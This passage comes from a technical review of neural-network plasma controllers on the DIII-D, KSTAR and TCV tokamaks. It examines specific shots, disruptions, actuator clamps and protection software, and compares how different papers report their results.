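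Seo and colleagues did not include the machine's lower bound on power in training. They restricted the network's commands to a range suited to the scenario, but this range evidently extended below the bound. The simulated plasma therefore received every power cut the network commanded. In shot 193277 the real plasma often did not, because the cautious controller frequently hit the bound. The network's only inputs were the five profiles, so it had no signal for the power actually delivered or for the clamp. Each time the clamp acted, the network had presumably chosen a triangularity to go with a power cut that the plasma did not receive.

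The paper attributes the failure to avoid the instability to this interference. That explanation is correct only if a further cut in power would have acted soon enough to prevent the instability.

The useful warning was probably shorter than 300 milliseconds, because the paper counts back from the disruption, whereas avoidance has to happen before the tearing mode. In shot 193273, the disruption came half a second after the mode. If the forecast in 193277 came before the mode, then the mode ended the plasma in less than 300 milliseconds, and only the remainder was useful warning. The paper may also use "disruption" loosely for the start of the instability, in which case all 300 milliseconds were available. Rothstein and colleagues put the timescale of beam heating at about 50 milliseconds and the time in which the plasma loses its heat at 50 to 100 milliseconds. A warning of 200 milliseconds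 would probably have allowed a significant drop in pressure, but a warning of 50 milliseconds would not.

It is also uncertain whether less heating would have helped. Seo and colleagues note that lowering the pressure can itself set off a tearing mode under some conditions, and that this instability is difficult to avoid. They plot the model's predicted tearability for a range of beam powers during the shot. This comes closest to testing what a deeper cut would have done, but it relies on the same model used to train the controller. Repeating the shot with a lower bound would provide much stronger evidence, but the text does not describe such a repeat.

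The clamp changed the network's command and removed the response the network had learned in training. It is plausible but unproven that the clamp caused the loss of the plasma. The shot belongs in the record as a disruption during the flat-top, with the clamp as the intervention and the paper's explanation as the stated cause.

Including the bound in training might only partly solve the problem. A network trained this way could learn the best triangularity to use once the power can go no lower. It could not learn to keep some power in reserve, because each training step covered only 25 milliseconds and did not reward leaving room to manoeuvre. Learning that would require longer training episodes. Alternatively, a supervisory layer could lower the bound when the tearability is high, giving up H-mode to save the plasma. This could have acted in shot 193277 without any new training, but every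 false alarm would reduce the experiment's performance.

As with the interlock in TCV shot 87970, a reasonable rule interacted badly with a new controller because nobody had designed the two together. But the TCV interlock disrupted a plasma that was following its targets, while the DIII-D clamp only blocked a possible remedy for a plasma already heading for trouble. Counting both as disruptions caused by protection would overstate the clamp's role.

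### The lost current in shot 193282

ITER will use radio-frequency heating as well as beams, and this heating can affect the plasma's stability by changing its temperature profile. In shot 193282, Seo and colleagues added a steady 1.8 megawatts of radio-frequency heating, aimed at the core, to see whether the network could still keep tearability low. The added heating followed a preset program that the network did not control.

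At 3.1 seconds, the machine suddenly lost control of the plasma current, and $q_{95}$ rose from 3 to 4. For a fixed magnetic field and shape, $q_{95}$ is inversely proportional to the current, so the rise corresponds to losing about a quarter of it:

$$\frac{I_{\text{after}}}{I_{\text{before}}} \approx \frac{3}{4}.$$

The estimate is rough because the shape was also changing. The tearability jumped above the threshold at 3.2 seconds, then fell while the network was still in control. The plasma disrupted before the planned end of the flat-top. The authors attribute this to insufficient current and describe the loss of current control as unintentional and not directly related to the AI.

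Most of the evidence supports the paper's explanation. The network did not control the plasma current, and the paper reports no similar loss in shots 193280 or 193281, where a network controlled the same two quantities. Hardware failures can also disrupt a plasma under any controller.

The word "directly" leaves room for an indirect route. Changes in beam power alter the plasma's temperature and electrical resistance, so the coils that drive the current have to compensate. The network also changed the triangularity by much more than operators usually do, as Seo and colleagues acknowledge. They checked that ITER's coils could produce such shapes, but this does not show that DIII-D's coils and power supplies had enough margin at 3.1 seconds in this shot. A shaping coil at its limit could in principle disturb the current. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, but it doesn't name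 the part that failed either. The requested current, the voltage on the coils that drive it and the shaping-coil currents just before 3.1 seconds would probably settle the question.

Until someone publishes those signals, the authors' explanation is the best one available. Because it is unproven, the shot should still count as a disruption under learned control. A separate note should record that the stated cause lay outside the network, so that the shot isn't counted as a failure to avoid tearing.

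Seo and colleagues also present the accident as evidence that their controller is robust. The tearability fell after the jump, but the plasma had moved into easier conditions. Tearing modes are less likely at a $q_{95}$ of 4 than at 3, as they point out when comparing their results with the 2020 controller, whose test shot ran at about 4. For that comparison they use a normalised fusion gain proportional to $\beta_N/q_{95}^2$, which falls by 44% when $q_{95}$ goes from 3 to 4 at equal pressure. Some of the recovery in shot 193282 may therefore have come from the loss of current rather than from the network's actions.

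The paper reports no abort, fallback or mitigation in this shot or in 193277. DIII-D has software that can provide them. Rea (2026), in *AI-accelerated fusion*, describes tests in which DIII-D's supervisory layer started a fast shutdown when the predicted disruption risk crossed a preset threshold, and tests in which it triggered gas injection. Seo and colleagues do not say whether any such response was enabled during their session. In 193282, an early ramp-down after 3.1 seconds might have ended the shot in an abort instead of a disruption, and the plasma was no longer in the scenario the team had set out to study anyway.

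### Before and after shot 193277

Seo and colleagues divide the session at shot 193277, the first they count as having learned control. All the earlier shots disrupted except 193266, the low-pressure reference. From 193277 on, only 193277 and 193282 disrupted. The average pressure added up over each shot also rose, as expected when plasmas last longer.

The text gives no total for either learned-control or conventional shots. It describes four learned-control shots but not 193278 and 193279, whose numbers fall between them. If both were plasmas from this session and 193282 was the last shot, then two of six disrupted under learned control. If neither was, two of four did. The text describes only two conventional shots individually, one stable and one disrupted. Half of the described shots therefore disrupted under each kind of control, but this is a coincidence of which shots the authors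 chose as examples. Their account of the whole session is much more favourable to the network.

However, the "before" group mixes shots that never had learned control with shots in which a tearing mode began before the network started. It would be unfair to count the second kind against the network, but they also don't show how conventional control would have performed during the network's part of the shot, because the tearing mode had already begun. A fairer comparison would include only the conventional shots that were still free of tearing modes at the usual handover time. The text gives neither the number of such shots nor the handover time.

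The network may not have been the only thing that changed between the groups of shots. Up to shot 193276, some plasmas developed a tearing mode before the network took over, but the authors mention no such case after that. The network cannot have caused this difference, because it was not yet running. The team may have moved the handover earlier or improved the opening phase of the shot, the machine may have been in better condition, or the difference may have been chance. Rothstein and colleagues warn that shots are not reproducible and that poor machine conditions can change the result of the same experiment. Whatever helped the plasmas reach the handover without a tearing mode could also have helped them afterwards. Alternating between conventional and learned control would have made this much easier to rule out.

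Seo and colleagues argue that their results are stronger evidence than the number of shots suggests, because each shot contains many control cycles in which both the plasma and the commands vary. This is reasonable for tearability, which the network could influence repeatedly within a shot, but not for disruptions, because each plasma can disrupt only once. For disruptions, the session gives between four and six outcomes under learned control, and Seo and colleagues attribute one of the two losses to a clamp and the other to a fault outside the network.

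## What do other learned-control experiments on DIII-D report?

Most of the other learned-control papers from DIII-D show one to four shots and focus on how closely the plasma followed its targets. Only one gives a success rate for a series of shots. Sonker, Capone and colleagues (2025) report in *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* that they avoided tearing modes in four of eight shots, but a second paper on the same session reports three of the eight differently.

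### The protective rules in PACMAN

Many of these controllers ran inside PACMAN ("Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning"), a framework that gives teams a common way to connect a trained model to the machine. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* described it in November 2025. In every cycle, data pass through four software blocks, for inputs, models, controllers and outputs.

The input block checks for errors such as a magnetic reconstruction that failed to converge, a temperature at or below zero, or a measurement that is too old. If an essential input fails, the model usually does not run, and any controller that depends on it issues no command in that cycle. If two controllers issue conflicting commands, the output block sends neither and notifies the operators. The remaining commands then pass through a final set of clamps on gas-valve voltages, beam power, microwave power,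 mirror angles and the currents in the coils that make three-dimensional fields. These clamps are partly a backup, because lower-level software already imposes many of the same limits.

These safeguards protect the machine from bad commands, but they can't supply a good command when the plasma needs one. The framework paper warns that inaction can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. It mentions preset ramp-downs as a possible future addition, so the version it describes has inhibits and clamps but no fallback. It also calls its rule for conflicting commands naive. A controller built to raise the pressure and one built to prevent instabilities will probably conflict most often near a stability limit, where a missing command matters most.

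The paper does not report how often any of these rules acted, in total or in any single experiment. The information presumably exists, because PACMAN's error checks also show the control room which inputs failed during the last shot.

Control software can also fail by running late, which none of these rules addresses. Rothstein, Erickson and colleagues explain in *Parallelized Real-time Physics Codes for Plasma Control on DIII-D* (2025) that an algorithm that overruns its cycle can cause errors across the whole control system. In their tests, a program that helps aim the microwaves normally took about 20 milliseconds but once took nearly 40, though they mention no harm to the plasma.

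The PACMAN paper reports that the system is too slow to deal with vertical displacement events. PACMAN's controllers adjust heating, gas and similar quantities while other software keeps the plasma vertically stable.

### Two accounts of one tearing-mode session

Sonker, Capone and colleagues had a two-hour session on DIII-D to look for the best places to deposit microwaves from sources called gyrotrons. They used a scenario that holds heat well and could suit a power plant, but is very prone to tearing modes.

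They used Bayesian optimisation, a method for choosing each new trial from the results so far. A neural network first predicts how long the plasma will last before a tearing mode appears. A statistical model then corrects that prediction after every shot, and the software picks the heating profile $a$ that maximises

$$\mu(a) + \alpha\,\sigma(a).$$

Here $\mu$ is the predicted time before a tearing mode, $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of that prediction, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the search favours untested options. The team converted the chosen profile into mirror angles and, according to the paper, kept them fixed for the whole shot, so this counts as a learned trajectory.

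For comparison, the team found 61 earlier DIII-D shots with similar settings, of which 47 developed a tearing mode. The success rate therefore rose from 23% to 50%, the 117% improvement given in the abstract. The team says that eight shots are too few for statistical significance.

The paper also reports that the plasma stayed stable for 3,339 milliseconds on average, against 2,424 in the earlier shots. This comparison is harder to interpret because the new average includes the four shots without a tearing mode, which lasted until the team ended them. In the four shots with a tearing mode, it appeared after only 2,320 milliseconds on average. The paper describes the earlier average once as the time to a tearing mode and once as the time under stability. If that average covers only shots that developed a tearing mode, the new method did not delay the modes it failed to prevent.

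*Interpreting AI for Fusion* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2025) also covers this session, which it describes as a test of a network that predicts tearing modes. The two papers share several authors. The table compares the two papers' accounts of the eight shots in the optimisation series.

| Shot | Optimisation paper | Prediction paper |
|---|---|---|
| 199599 | Avoided | Tearing mode, correctly predicted |
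| 199601 | Avoided | Stable, with extra microwave power |
| 199602 | Tearing mode | Tearing mode, at lower plasma current |
| 199603 | Tearing mode | Tearing mode, at lower plasma current |
| 199604 | Avoided | Not described |
| 199605 | Tearing mode | Avoided |
| 199606 | Tearing mode, very late | Avoided |
| 199607 | Avoided | Avoided |

Each column contains four shots without a tearing mode, so the totals match, but the columns have only two of those shots in common.

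The disagreement over shot 199606 is the easiest to explain. Sonker, Capone and colleagues place its tearing mode just before the planned reduction in heating, with very little loss of pressure, and they call the last two shots tricky to judge. Farre-Kaga and colleagues labelled a tearing mode in their training data only if strong magnetic fluctuations lasted 50 milliseconds, so a late, weak mode might not qualify. That criterion doesn't explain shot 199605, which had the earliest tearing mode of the eight in the optimisation paper, or shot 199599, where the disagreement is reversed. One of the papers may have a mistake in its list. The magnetic signals should resolve the disagreement.

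The accounts also differ on what controlled the heating. According to Farre-Kaga and colleagues, the controller moved the microwaves to the $q=2$ surface in shots 199605 to 199607 when the network predicted a tearing mode. This is the threshold scheme described earlier, and it is incompatible with mirrors that stayed still throughout each shot. It is therefore unclear whether 199607 succeeded because of a plan made before the shot or a prediction made during it. The extra microwave power in 199601 and the lower current in 199602 and 199603 also seem inconsistent with the optimisation paper's statement that the other settings stayed identical.

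Even shot 199607, which both papers count as a success, may not have been free of tearing. *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) reanalysed the session's electron-temperature signals with a different program, which flagged renewed tearing activity at 3.4 seconds. The optimisation paper reports 3.654 seconds of stability for the shot. A flag in one type of signal may mark something too small to matter, so this is a reason to check the shot rather than reclassify it.

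Farre-Kaga and colleagues report a success rate of 82% for prediction rather than control. Their network was right about nine of the session's eleven shots, including several in which it predicted a tearing mode that then occurred. It failed on shots 199602 and 199603, where a different instability set off the tearing mode. They count only three of the eleven shots as active avoidance. In their conference summary, Rothstein and colleagues show just one controlled shot beside one uncontrolled shot.

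Mirror speed limits how much any predictor can achieve here. In the reference shot, 199597, the network predicted the tearing mode 0.4 seconds ahead. In separate steering tests by Rothstein, Erickson and colleagues, the mirrors needed about half a second to reach their targets from a common starting position. Shorter moves take less time, but a correct warning can still come too late for the mirrors to get into position.

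Neither paper mentions a disruption, a clamp or an inhibit in this session. Sonker, Capone and colleagues write that they lowered the heating and ended each plasma after a few seconds, so even the shots with tearing modes seem to have reached a planned end. A "failure" here meant lost performance. In the ITER baseline scenario, which Seo and colleagues used, a tearing mode often leads to the loss of the whole plasma, so the two success rates should not be combined.

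### Pressure, waves and profiles

In shot 204975, a learned controller adjusted the normalised pressure and tried to create internal transport barriers, which are layers inside the plasma that heat crosses slowly. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* calls this "full ML control". One network estimated the state of the barriers and selected one of three others, which set the microwave power and the beam power near the centre and further out. Fixed safety limits still applied. The paper shows inputs and commands from this one shot but does not report the tracking error, a comparison shot or how the shot ended. It refers to a manuscript by Wakatsuki, then still in preparation, for the results.

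The same paper describes a controller for Alfvén eigenmodes, which are waves that fast particles from the beams can drive. A network estimates how strong the waves are, and a simple rule changes the beam power in proportion to the gap between that estimate and a target:

$$\Delta P = K\,(A_{\text{target}} - A_{\text{estimated}}).$$

The operator sets $K$, and limits apply to both the power and its rate of change. The team tested the controller while the plasma current was rising in a DIII-D shot. The paper gives no shot number and does not report whether the power reached a limit.

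For profile control, the team used model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best set of future commands from a model of the plasma. A network compresses the measured profiles into about ten numbers whose behaviour is nearly linear, so a standard solver can find the commands within 10 milliseconds. Because the solver takes the hardware limits as an input, it can account for a lower bound on beam power, which the network in shot 193277 could not do. The paper reports accurate control of rotation and density at 33 points, again without giving shot numbers or describing how the shots ended, and refers to a manuscript by Shousha and colleagues that was also in preparation.

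One source lists four more experiments without describing them, including the controller of Seo and colleagues, the image-based exhaust controller in *Regulation Compliant AI for Fusion* (2025) and a pressure controller that Char and colleagues published in 2023. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks* (Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues, 2026) adds that Char's team trained its networks on a model learned from past DIII-D shots and also used them to control differences in rotation. Neither source gives the number of shots in that work or how they ended.

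Sonker, Farre Kaga and colleagues took the same approach to the whole rotation profile. They trained 25 models on about 18,000 past shots, then trained the control network on all 25 models so that it would not depend on the errors of any one. In shot 203022, the network took over at 1.5 seconds and responded to two changes of target, but a steady offset remained. After the second change, the rotation near the centre jumped. The team checked for tearing modes and other instabilities but found no clear cause. At about 5.2 seconds, the rotation returned towards its target without controller action, so this recovery is not evidence of good control.

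The team had trouble with the gyrotrons and beams during the session. The paper does not specify whether this affected shot 203022 or other shots, or how many shots there were. If the trouble spoiled the other shots, the published example is the best of an unknown number.

In November 2026, Sonker, Hu and colleagues addressed one likely cause of the offset in a follow-up paper, *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*. The first network had trained on smooth profiles reconstructed after each shot, but the machine supplies noisier estimates in real time. They added a model that makes the training data resemble the real-time signals. They tested this approach in two shots, which they call demonstrations rather than statistical evidence.

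In shot 206591, the typical error in rotation was about 20% of the average target. In shot 206589, the error in electron temperature was about 52%. The temperature was already climbing steeply when the network took over, and it stayed above the target. Microwave heating would have raised it further, and the network used none. The team calculated both errors from 1.5 to 4.0 seconds, so both plasmas presumably lasted until at least 4.0 seconds, but the paper does not describe how they ended.

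Shot 206591 also shows a weakness in protection that relies on detecting invalid inputs. Soon after the handover, the measured rotation spiked, which the paper attributes largely to measurement errors. The network cut the outer beam power in response, and the rotation then fell too far. Checks like PACMAN's catch missing, old or impossible values, but a wrong value that looks possible can pass all of them, and the controller then acts on it. The paper acknowledges that the network's training did not include sensor or actuator failures, although these are common on the machine.

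### When a microwave source fails

*Robust Control of ECH Deposition Profiles on DIII-D* (Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that handles gyrotron failures. The user or PACMAN specifies where in the plasma the microwave heating should go, rather than settings for each gyrotron. A network predicts where each beam would deposit its power at various mirror angles. A conventional search algorithm then finds the combination of angles and powers that best matches the request. When a gyrotron fails, the software receives a fault signal, counts that gyrotron's power as zero and searches again.

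This happened by chance in shot 205838, when one of five gyrotrons failed at 3.6 seconds, just as the requested profile changed. The software redistributed the other four, and the heating came close to the new target once the mirrors had moved, which took about 150 milliseconds. The normal control method could handle the loss, so the system needed no fallback.

In shot 205907, another gyrotron failed and the software again calculated a good replacement. This time, an error kept the mirrors from responding until 2 seconds into the shot, so the heating in the plasma did not match the calculated profile. The paper therefore calls this a simulated demonstration of fault handling. Later in the shot, the mirrors followed the plasma as it moved up and down by more than 10 centimetres.

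If only the commands were logged, both shots would appear to have recovered successfully. Both failures count as faults rather than interventions in the sense used here, because the equipment did not carry out the command and no other software replaced the command. The paper also shows shots 205902 and 205905, but it does not describe how any of the four shots ended.

### Shape control on the real machine

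The 2025 work by Subbotin and colleagues on magnetic control without reconstruction includes simulations and two series of experiments on DIII-D. They discuss shots 201381, 201382 and 201395 from the first series and give error statistics for eleven shots from the second. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* cites the version published in 2026, whose title begins "Demonstration of reconstruction-free static magnetic control". The added word "static" clarifies that the networks held one fixed shape and did not move the plasma through a sequence of shapes.

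Shot 201382 is the strongest test of the network's independence. The team extended learned control from half a second to three seconds and switched off the separate fast loop for vertical position at 3 seconds. Control stayed as good until the end of the shot, so the network could keep this plasma vertically stable without that loop. It controlled the shape less well. The heating was stronger than in the training case, and the outer edge of the plasma moved much closer to the wall.

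The team designed the system to take over near the end of shots so that tests would not disturb other groups' experiments. The paper does not report the number of handovers, or any abort or fallback.

The error statistics give some indirect evidence about how the shots ended. They cover the last 100 milliseconds of learned control in each of the eleven shots. With one of the two networks, the average shape error was usually below 1.2 centimetres, and a plasma drifting into the wall would have produced a much larger error. The network therefore probably still had control at the end of its period in most of these shots, though perhaps not all. The statistics don't cover the shutdown that followed.

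Subbotin and colleagues suggest that a future power plant could treat any plasma outside the network's training range as a failure and activate machine protection. This would supply the fallback that PACMAN lacks, but it could also end shots that the network would have handled. One of their networks, trained on plasmas with only brief heating, kept control under continuous heating of 7.5 megawatts, though with larger errors.

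*Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) reports two further experiments with a learned shape controller. One moved the X-point sideways by 5 centimetres, and the other compared two positions of the whole plasma. The average shape errors on the machine were between 2.6 and 3.4 centimetres, and the X-point errors between 2.8 and 6.9 centimetres. One of the experiments used shots 205576 and 205580, and the other used only 205580.

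## What do the KSTAR papers report?

The KSTAR papers describe four shots in which a neural network helped to control the plasma in real time. They report no disruption, abort or fallback in any of the four. In three shots the network only supplied an estimate to a conventional controller, and in the fourth it set part of the command. Earlier KSTAR experiments used networks to plan shots in advance, so they had no learned controller to take over from.

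### Plans made before the shot

Jaemin Seo, who later led the tearing-mode work on DIII-D, and colleagues at Seoul National University trained a network to find settings that would bring a KSTAR plasma to a requested normalised pressure, $\beta_N$. *Feedforward Beta Control In The Kstar Tokamak By Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that the first network was trained using a second one, which simulated the plasma's response based on five years of KSTAR data. In feedforward control, the settings follow a preset programme regardless of what the plasma does.

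A conference paper from the same year explains the planning step by step. Seo, Na and colleagues, in *Simultaneous control of multiple 0D parameters by using deep reinforcement learning*, set targets for $\beta_N$, $q_{95}$ and the internal inductance $l_i$, which is higher when the current concentrates in the middle of the plasma. The network chose nine settings: the plasma current, the power of three beams and five numbers for the plasma's size and shape. In the simulator, the beam powers changed at once and the other settings moved to their new values over one second. The plasma then had another second to settle before the network received its reward:

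$$R = -\sqrt{\frac{1}{3}\sum_{y}\left(\frac{y - y_{\text{target}}}{\epsilon_y}\right)^2}$$

The sum covers three quantities, with tolerances $\epsilon_y$ of 0.1 for $\beta_N$, 0.4 for $q_{95}$ and 0.04 for $l_i$, so missing the $\beta_N$ target by 0.1 counts as much as missing the $q_{95}$ target by 0.4.

The two-second horizon is much longer than the 25 milliseconds of the later DIII-D network. In simulation, the plans used the extra time, often taking the plasma to its target by an indirect route because the current inside it needs about a second to redistribute. The reward depends only on where the plasma ends up, with no penalty for passing close to an instability on the way. Kim (2023), in *Recent progress in tokamak plasma control based on reinforcement learning*, notes that the 2021 network cannot avoid large-scale instabilities because its simulator cannot predict them. The simulator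 therefore could not have been used to calculate such a penalty.

Kim's simulations point to a second weakness. Two networks brought $\beta_N$ to a target of 2.75 in a simulated KSTAR without random variation, but neither got it above 2.2 once random variation was added. A preset plan is even less likely to cope, because it cannot react to events during the shot.

The plans nevertheless worked well on the machine. A conference abstract by Seo, Na and colleagues, *Machine-Learning-based 0D Parameter Control on KSTAR*, reports several experiments, including some that controlled $\beta_N$ through the plasma's shape alone and at least one that reached a $\beta_N$ of about 3. Seo's doctoral thesis, *강화학습을 이용한 KSTAR 토카막 운전 궤적 설계* (2022) ("Designing KSTAR operation trajectories with reinforcement learning"), lists three pressure tests, with $\beta_N$ targets of 2.4 and 1.8 in the first, 2.7 in the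 second and 3.5 in the third. Its abstract says the result was within tolerance of the target. The third target is well above the 3 reported in the conference abstract, so that test may have come later or fallen short. *Development of an operation trajectory design algorithm* (2022) reports another successful test, in which the network planned the plasma current and shape to meet several targets at once.

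If each of these tests had its own shot, there were at least four shots. The abstracts refer to "a series" and "several" experiments without giving a total, and they do not describe how the shots ended. The 2021 abstract mentions limitations as well as successes, and the limitations could include a plasma that went wrong. The endings should therefore be recorded as "unknown", which claims less than "no disruption reported".

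The network's role in the 2021 work is clear. Degrave and colleagues describe the work as producing feedforward signals, which the team then verified on KSTAR, and the thesis leaves real-time feedback to future research. KSTAR's protection system had no learned controller to override, but it could still have ended a plasma driven by bad feedforward signals.

### Aiming a microwave beam

Microwaves bend as they cross a plasma, so the mirror angle alone does not determine where they deposit their heat. The physics code TORBEAM can trace their path, but its fast version takes about 10 milliseconds and needs a temperature profile that KSTAR cannot measure in real time. In *TorbeamNN*, Rothstein, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained networks to reproduce the full code's results, using 2,712 moments from 336 KSTAR shots. Each network runs in about 50 microseconds.

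A conventional controller then turns the mirror according to

$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int e(t)\,dt .$$

Here $e$ is the difference between the target height for the heating and the height the network estimates. The first term responds to the present error. The second builds up while an error persists, which removes a steady offset. The mirror only starts to move about 20 milliseconds after a command, which limits what the faster calculation can achieve.

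The paper shows two shots. In the first, the mirror made a preset sweep without using the network's estimates. In the second, the estimates steered the mirror of one microwave source, the only one of three with working feedback. The team tuned the controller between the two shots, but the paper does not report how many shots this took. In the second shot, the average error was 0.535 centimetres between 5.1 and 15 seconds, which excludes the first 100 milliseconds of feedback that the team allowed for the controller to settle.

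Feedback began only at 5 seconds because the network had done poorly before the plasma enters H-mode at about 3 seconds. It is unclear whether the network was to blame. In the first shot, its early estimates disagreed with the full TORBEAM code, but Rothstein and colleagues trace this to outdated sensor settings in the magnetic reconstruction used to run the full code after the shot. If so, the reference was wrong, and the comparison cannot show how accurate the network was in that phase. The training data also contain no plasma current below 0.38 million amperes, so they don't cover the very beginning of any shot. Waiting was still reasonable, because the team had no good evidence that the early estimates were reliable.

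The paper mentions no disruption, abort, fallback or overridden command. Feedback continued for the rest of the control shot, so the plasma lasted at least 15 seconds. This is modest evidence of safety, because other software was holding the plasma in place and a bad estimate would mainly have led to heating the wrong part of it.

### Holding the density near the edge

*Control of pedestal-top electron density using RMP and gas puff at KSTAR* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that depends on machine learning. KSTAR measures the average density along five lines through the plasma. A network with only 900 parameters converts these averages and the plasma's position into a density profile in about 120 microseconds. The team trained the network on shots from 2022 and tested it on shots from 2023, after KSTAR had fitted tungsten tiles where the exhaust lands. The median error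 was 1.85%, which is good given that the machine had changed between training and testing.

A controller of the same form as the one for the microwaves compares the estimate with a target and adjusts two actuators. Coils that produce three-dimensional fields can only lower the density, by driving particles out of the plasma, and a gas valve can only raise it, by adding particles. The two commands nearly always have opposite signs, and the software sets any negative command to zero, so usually only one actuator is working.

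This is technically a clamp, and it is designed to act almost all the time. Anyone counting clamp activations in the machine's logs would find thousands in a shot where nothing had gone wrong, and would have to separate them from cases like DIII-D shot 193277, where a limit blocked a command that might have mattered.

The paper shows two shots, 36999 and 37650, from tests in several sessions, and doesn't give the total number of shots. Their median errors were 1.72% and 1.64%. In shot 36999, which used only the coils, the density overshot its target. The authors suspect this was caused by their tuning, which relied on uncalibrated density measurements. They set $K_p = 1/K$, where $K$ is the strength of the plasma's response to the coils. The uncalibrated data gave $K = -0.744$ and the calibrated data $K = -1.25$, so the controller's response to the present error was about 1.7 times too strong.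 If they are right, the overshoot came from the conventional part of the system, although a summary table would probably list it under machine learning.

The team decided on two precautions before shot 37650. The density estimate starts from zero when the controller switches on, so the controller would have requested the maximum amount of gas. To prevent this, the team withheld the gas command for the first 0.1 seconds. The plasma current was also higher than in shot 36999, and the team chose a different field pattern that it considered less disruptive. The paper mentions no intervention or early end in either shot.

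### Suppressing bursts at the edge

H-mode plasmas tend to expel bursts of heat and particles from their edge, which could damage the walls of a large reactor. Three-dimensional magnetic fields can suppress these bursts, but the fields also reduce the plasma's performance and can set off a disruption. Of the network's tasks on KSTAR, suppressing the bursts is the most directly connected with disruptions.

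Kim, Shousha and colleagues (2024), in *Highest fusion performance without harmful edge energy bursts in tokamak*, divided the work between two pieces of software. A conventional rule strengthens the field until the bursts stop, then weakens it to recover performance until they return. A network called ML-3D determines how the three rows of coils share the current and how their fields line up, with new values every millisecond. It learned from physics calculations for 8,490 KSTAR plasma states, and its purpose is to keep down the ratio

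$$r_B = \frac{B_{\text{core}}}{B_{\text{edge}}} .$$

A strong field at the edge suppresses the bursts, while a weak one in the core makes a disruption less likely.

ML-3D is the closest thing to a learned controller in the KSTAR papers, because its outputs become part of the coil commands. It was trained without reinforcement learning.

The paper describes one shot with ML-3D, number 31873. The bursts stopped 1.7 seconds after the system came on. A measure of fusion performance fell from about 0.17 to 0.10 and then recovered to 0.16. A filter smoothed the network's commands, because overly rapid changes could damage the coils. The coils' operating limits also kept the network from reducing $r_B$ further. This is the only named shot in these papers in which a hardware limit constrained a network, and the only effect seems to have been less optimisation. The paper does not report when the limits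 applied or for how long.

The authors credit the low $r_B$ early in the process with helping to avoid a disruption. They calculate that the standard coil setting would have given a much higher value at first and a similar one later. However, experimenters had already tuned the standard setting by hand to be safe, and the paper shows no matching shot that used it and disrupted. The plasma's survival in one shot therefore doesn't show that the network did more to prevent a disruption than an ordinary, well-chosen field would have.

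The paper describes one shot that used the network, ML-3D, and it ran on KSTAR. The abstract presents machine learning as part of a method used on both KSTAR and DIII-D, but the more than 30 shots reported across the two machines tested the rule that adjusts the field's strength. In the examples the paper describes of that rule, the team fixed the field's pattern in advance. The paper does not report how many of the more than 30 shots disrupted, if any.

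*Machine learning-based preemptive RMP control for ELM-crash suppression in KSTAR plasmas* describes an earlier KSTAR system that used machine learning to decide when to switch on the field. The algorithm does so while the edge pressure is still building up, because it is hard to predict when the first burst will occur.

### Waiting until the model is reliable

In all four shots, the learned part came on several seconds into the plasma.

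| Shot | What the network supplied | Switched on | Plasma lasted at least until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microwave control shot | Where the heating lands | 5 s | 15 s |
| 36999 | Density near the edge | 17 s | 22 s |
| 37650 | Density near the edge | 7 s | 10 s |
| 31873 | Division of the coil currents | 4.5 s | 8.7 s |

Only the TorbeamNN paper gives the model's reliability as the reason. That reason would also apply to the density network, which was trained only on flat-top data. There are few edge bursts to suppress before the plasma reaches H-mode.

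Waiting to hand over control is sensible and has little downside on a machine whose conventional software can already start a plasma. It also makes the record look better by leaving out start-up. A plasma that is still healthy after 5 or 17 seconds has already come through that difficult phase, and none of these networks had to keep it vertically stable afterwards. The TCV network took over after 87 milliseconds and commanded every coil, so it had far more opportunity to fail. Four KSTAR shots without a reported disruption are therefore no evidence that the KSTAR methods are safer.

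A fixed start time also protects only against problems that come at a predictable moment, so it would not help if the plasma dropped out of H-mode at 8 seconds. A training-range check like the one Subbotin and colleagues suggest for power plants would work throughout the shot. The check would be easy to add because Rothstein and colleagues list the minimum and maximum of every input. It would still miss unfamiliar combinations of values that are each within range.

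The papers on microwaves, density and edge bursts do not describe what protection was running in the background. KSTAR has had at least some protection available. Columbia University reports that a separate forecasting system let a plasma that would otherwise have disrupted continue until its intentional shutdown.

### Experiments since 2025

In October 2025, Asia Business Daily's *KSTAR Begins Full-Scale Experiments in Preparation for Future Fusion Reactors* described real-time control with machine learning as new to that year's campaign. The microwave and density networks had already run by then, so the description either refers to something more ambitious or is imprecise.

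No preprint posted since the start of 2025 seems to report a KSTAR shot in which a network trained by reinforcement learning commanded the actuators, though a journal or conference paper may describe one. *Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Fusion Scenario Development* (2026) still cites the planning papers of 2021 and 2022 for KSTAR. Seo's current group now works on feedback control, but so far in simulation. In *Model-resilient multivariable tokamak feedback control using reinforcement learning*, Choi, Nam and Seo (2026) trained a controller for a simulated ITER-sized plasma and tested it with false measurements and altered physics. They present its transfer to a real tokamak as a possibility.

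## What does a report that lists every shot show?

Most of the papers discussed so far show selected shots. Wang and colleagues plot every shot of their 2024 ramp-down experiment on TCV, including the failures, so readers can check the results. Nine shots used plans made by machine learning. Six of them ended at low current and low energy. At least two of the nine disrupted, including one of those six.

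Nine shots is a lot for one experiment but a small number for TCV. *Progress and Innovations in the TCV Tokamak Research Programme* (Theiler, 2025) reports 3,517 successful TCV discharges in 2024, about 390 times as many.

### Planning a ramp-down

The team first needed a simulator of a plasma that is powering down. They started from an equation for the plasma's stored energy $W$:

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\frac{W}{\tau_E} + P_{\text{ohm}} - P_{\text{rad}} + P_{\text{aux}}$$

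$\tau_E$ measures how long the plasma holds its heat. $P_{\text{ohm}}$ is the heating from the plasma's own current, $P_{\text{rad}}$ is the power it radiates away, and $P_{\text{aux}}$ is the power from beams and microwaves. A similar equation tracks the particles. Physicists are confident of the equation's general form, but much less sure of $\tau_E$ and the radiated power while plasma conditions are changing. The team therefore fitted formulas and small neural networks to data from past shots. For $\tau_E$, the network could adjust a conventional formula by at most 25% in either direction.

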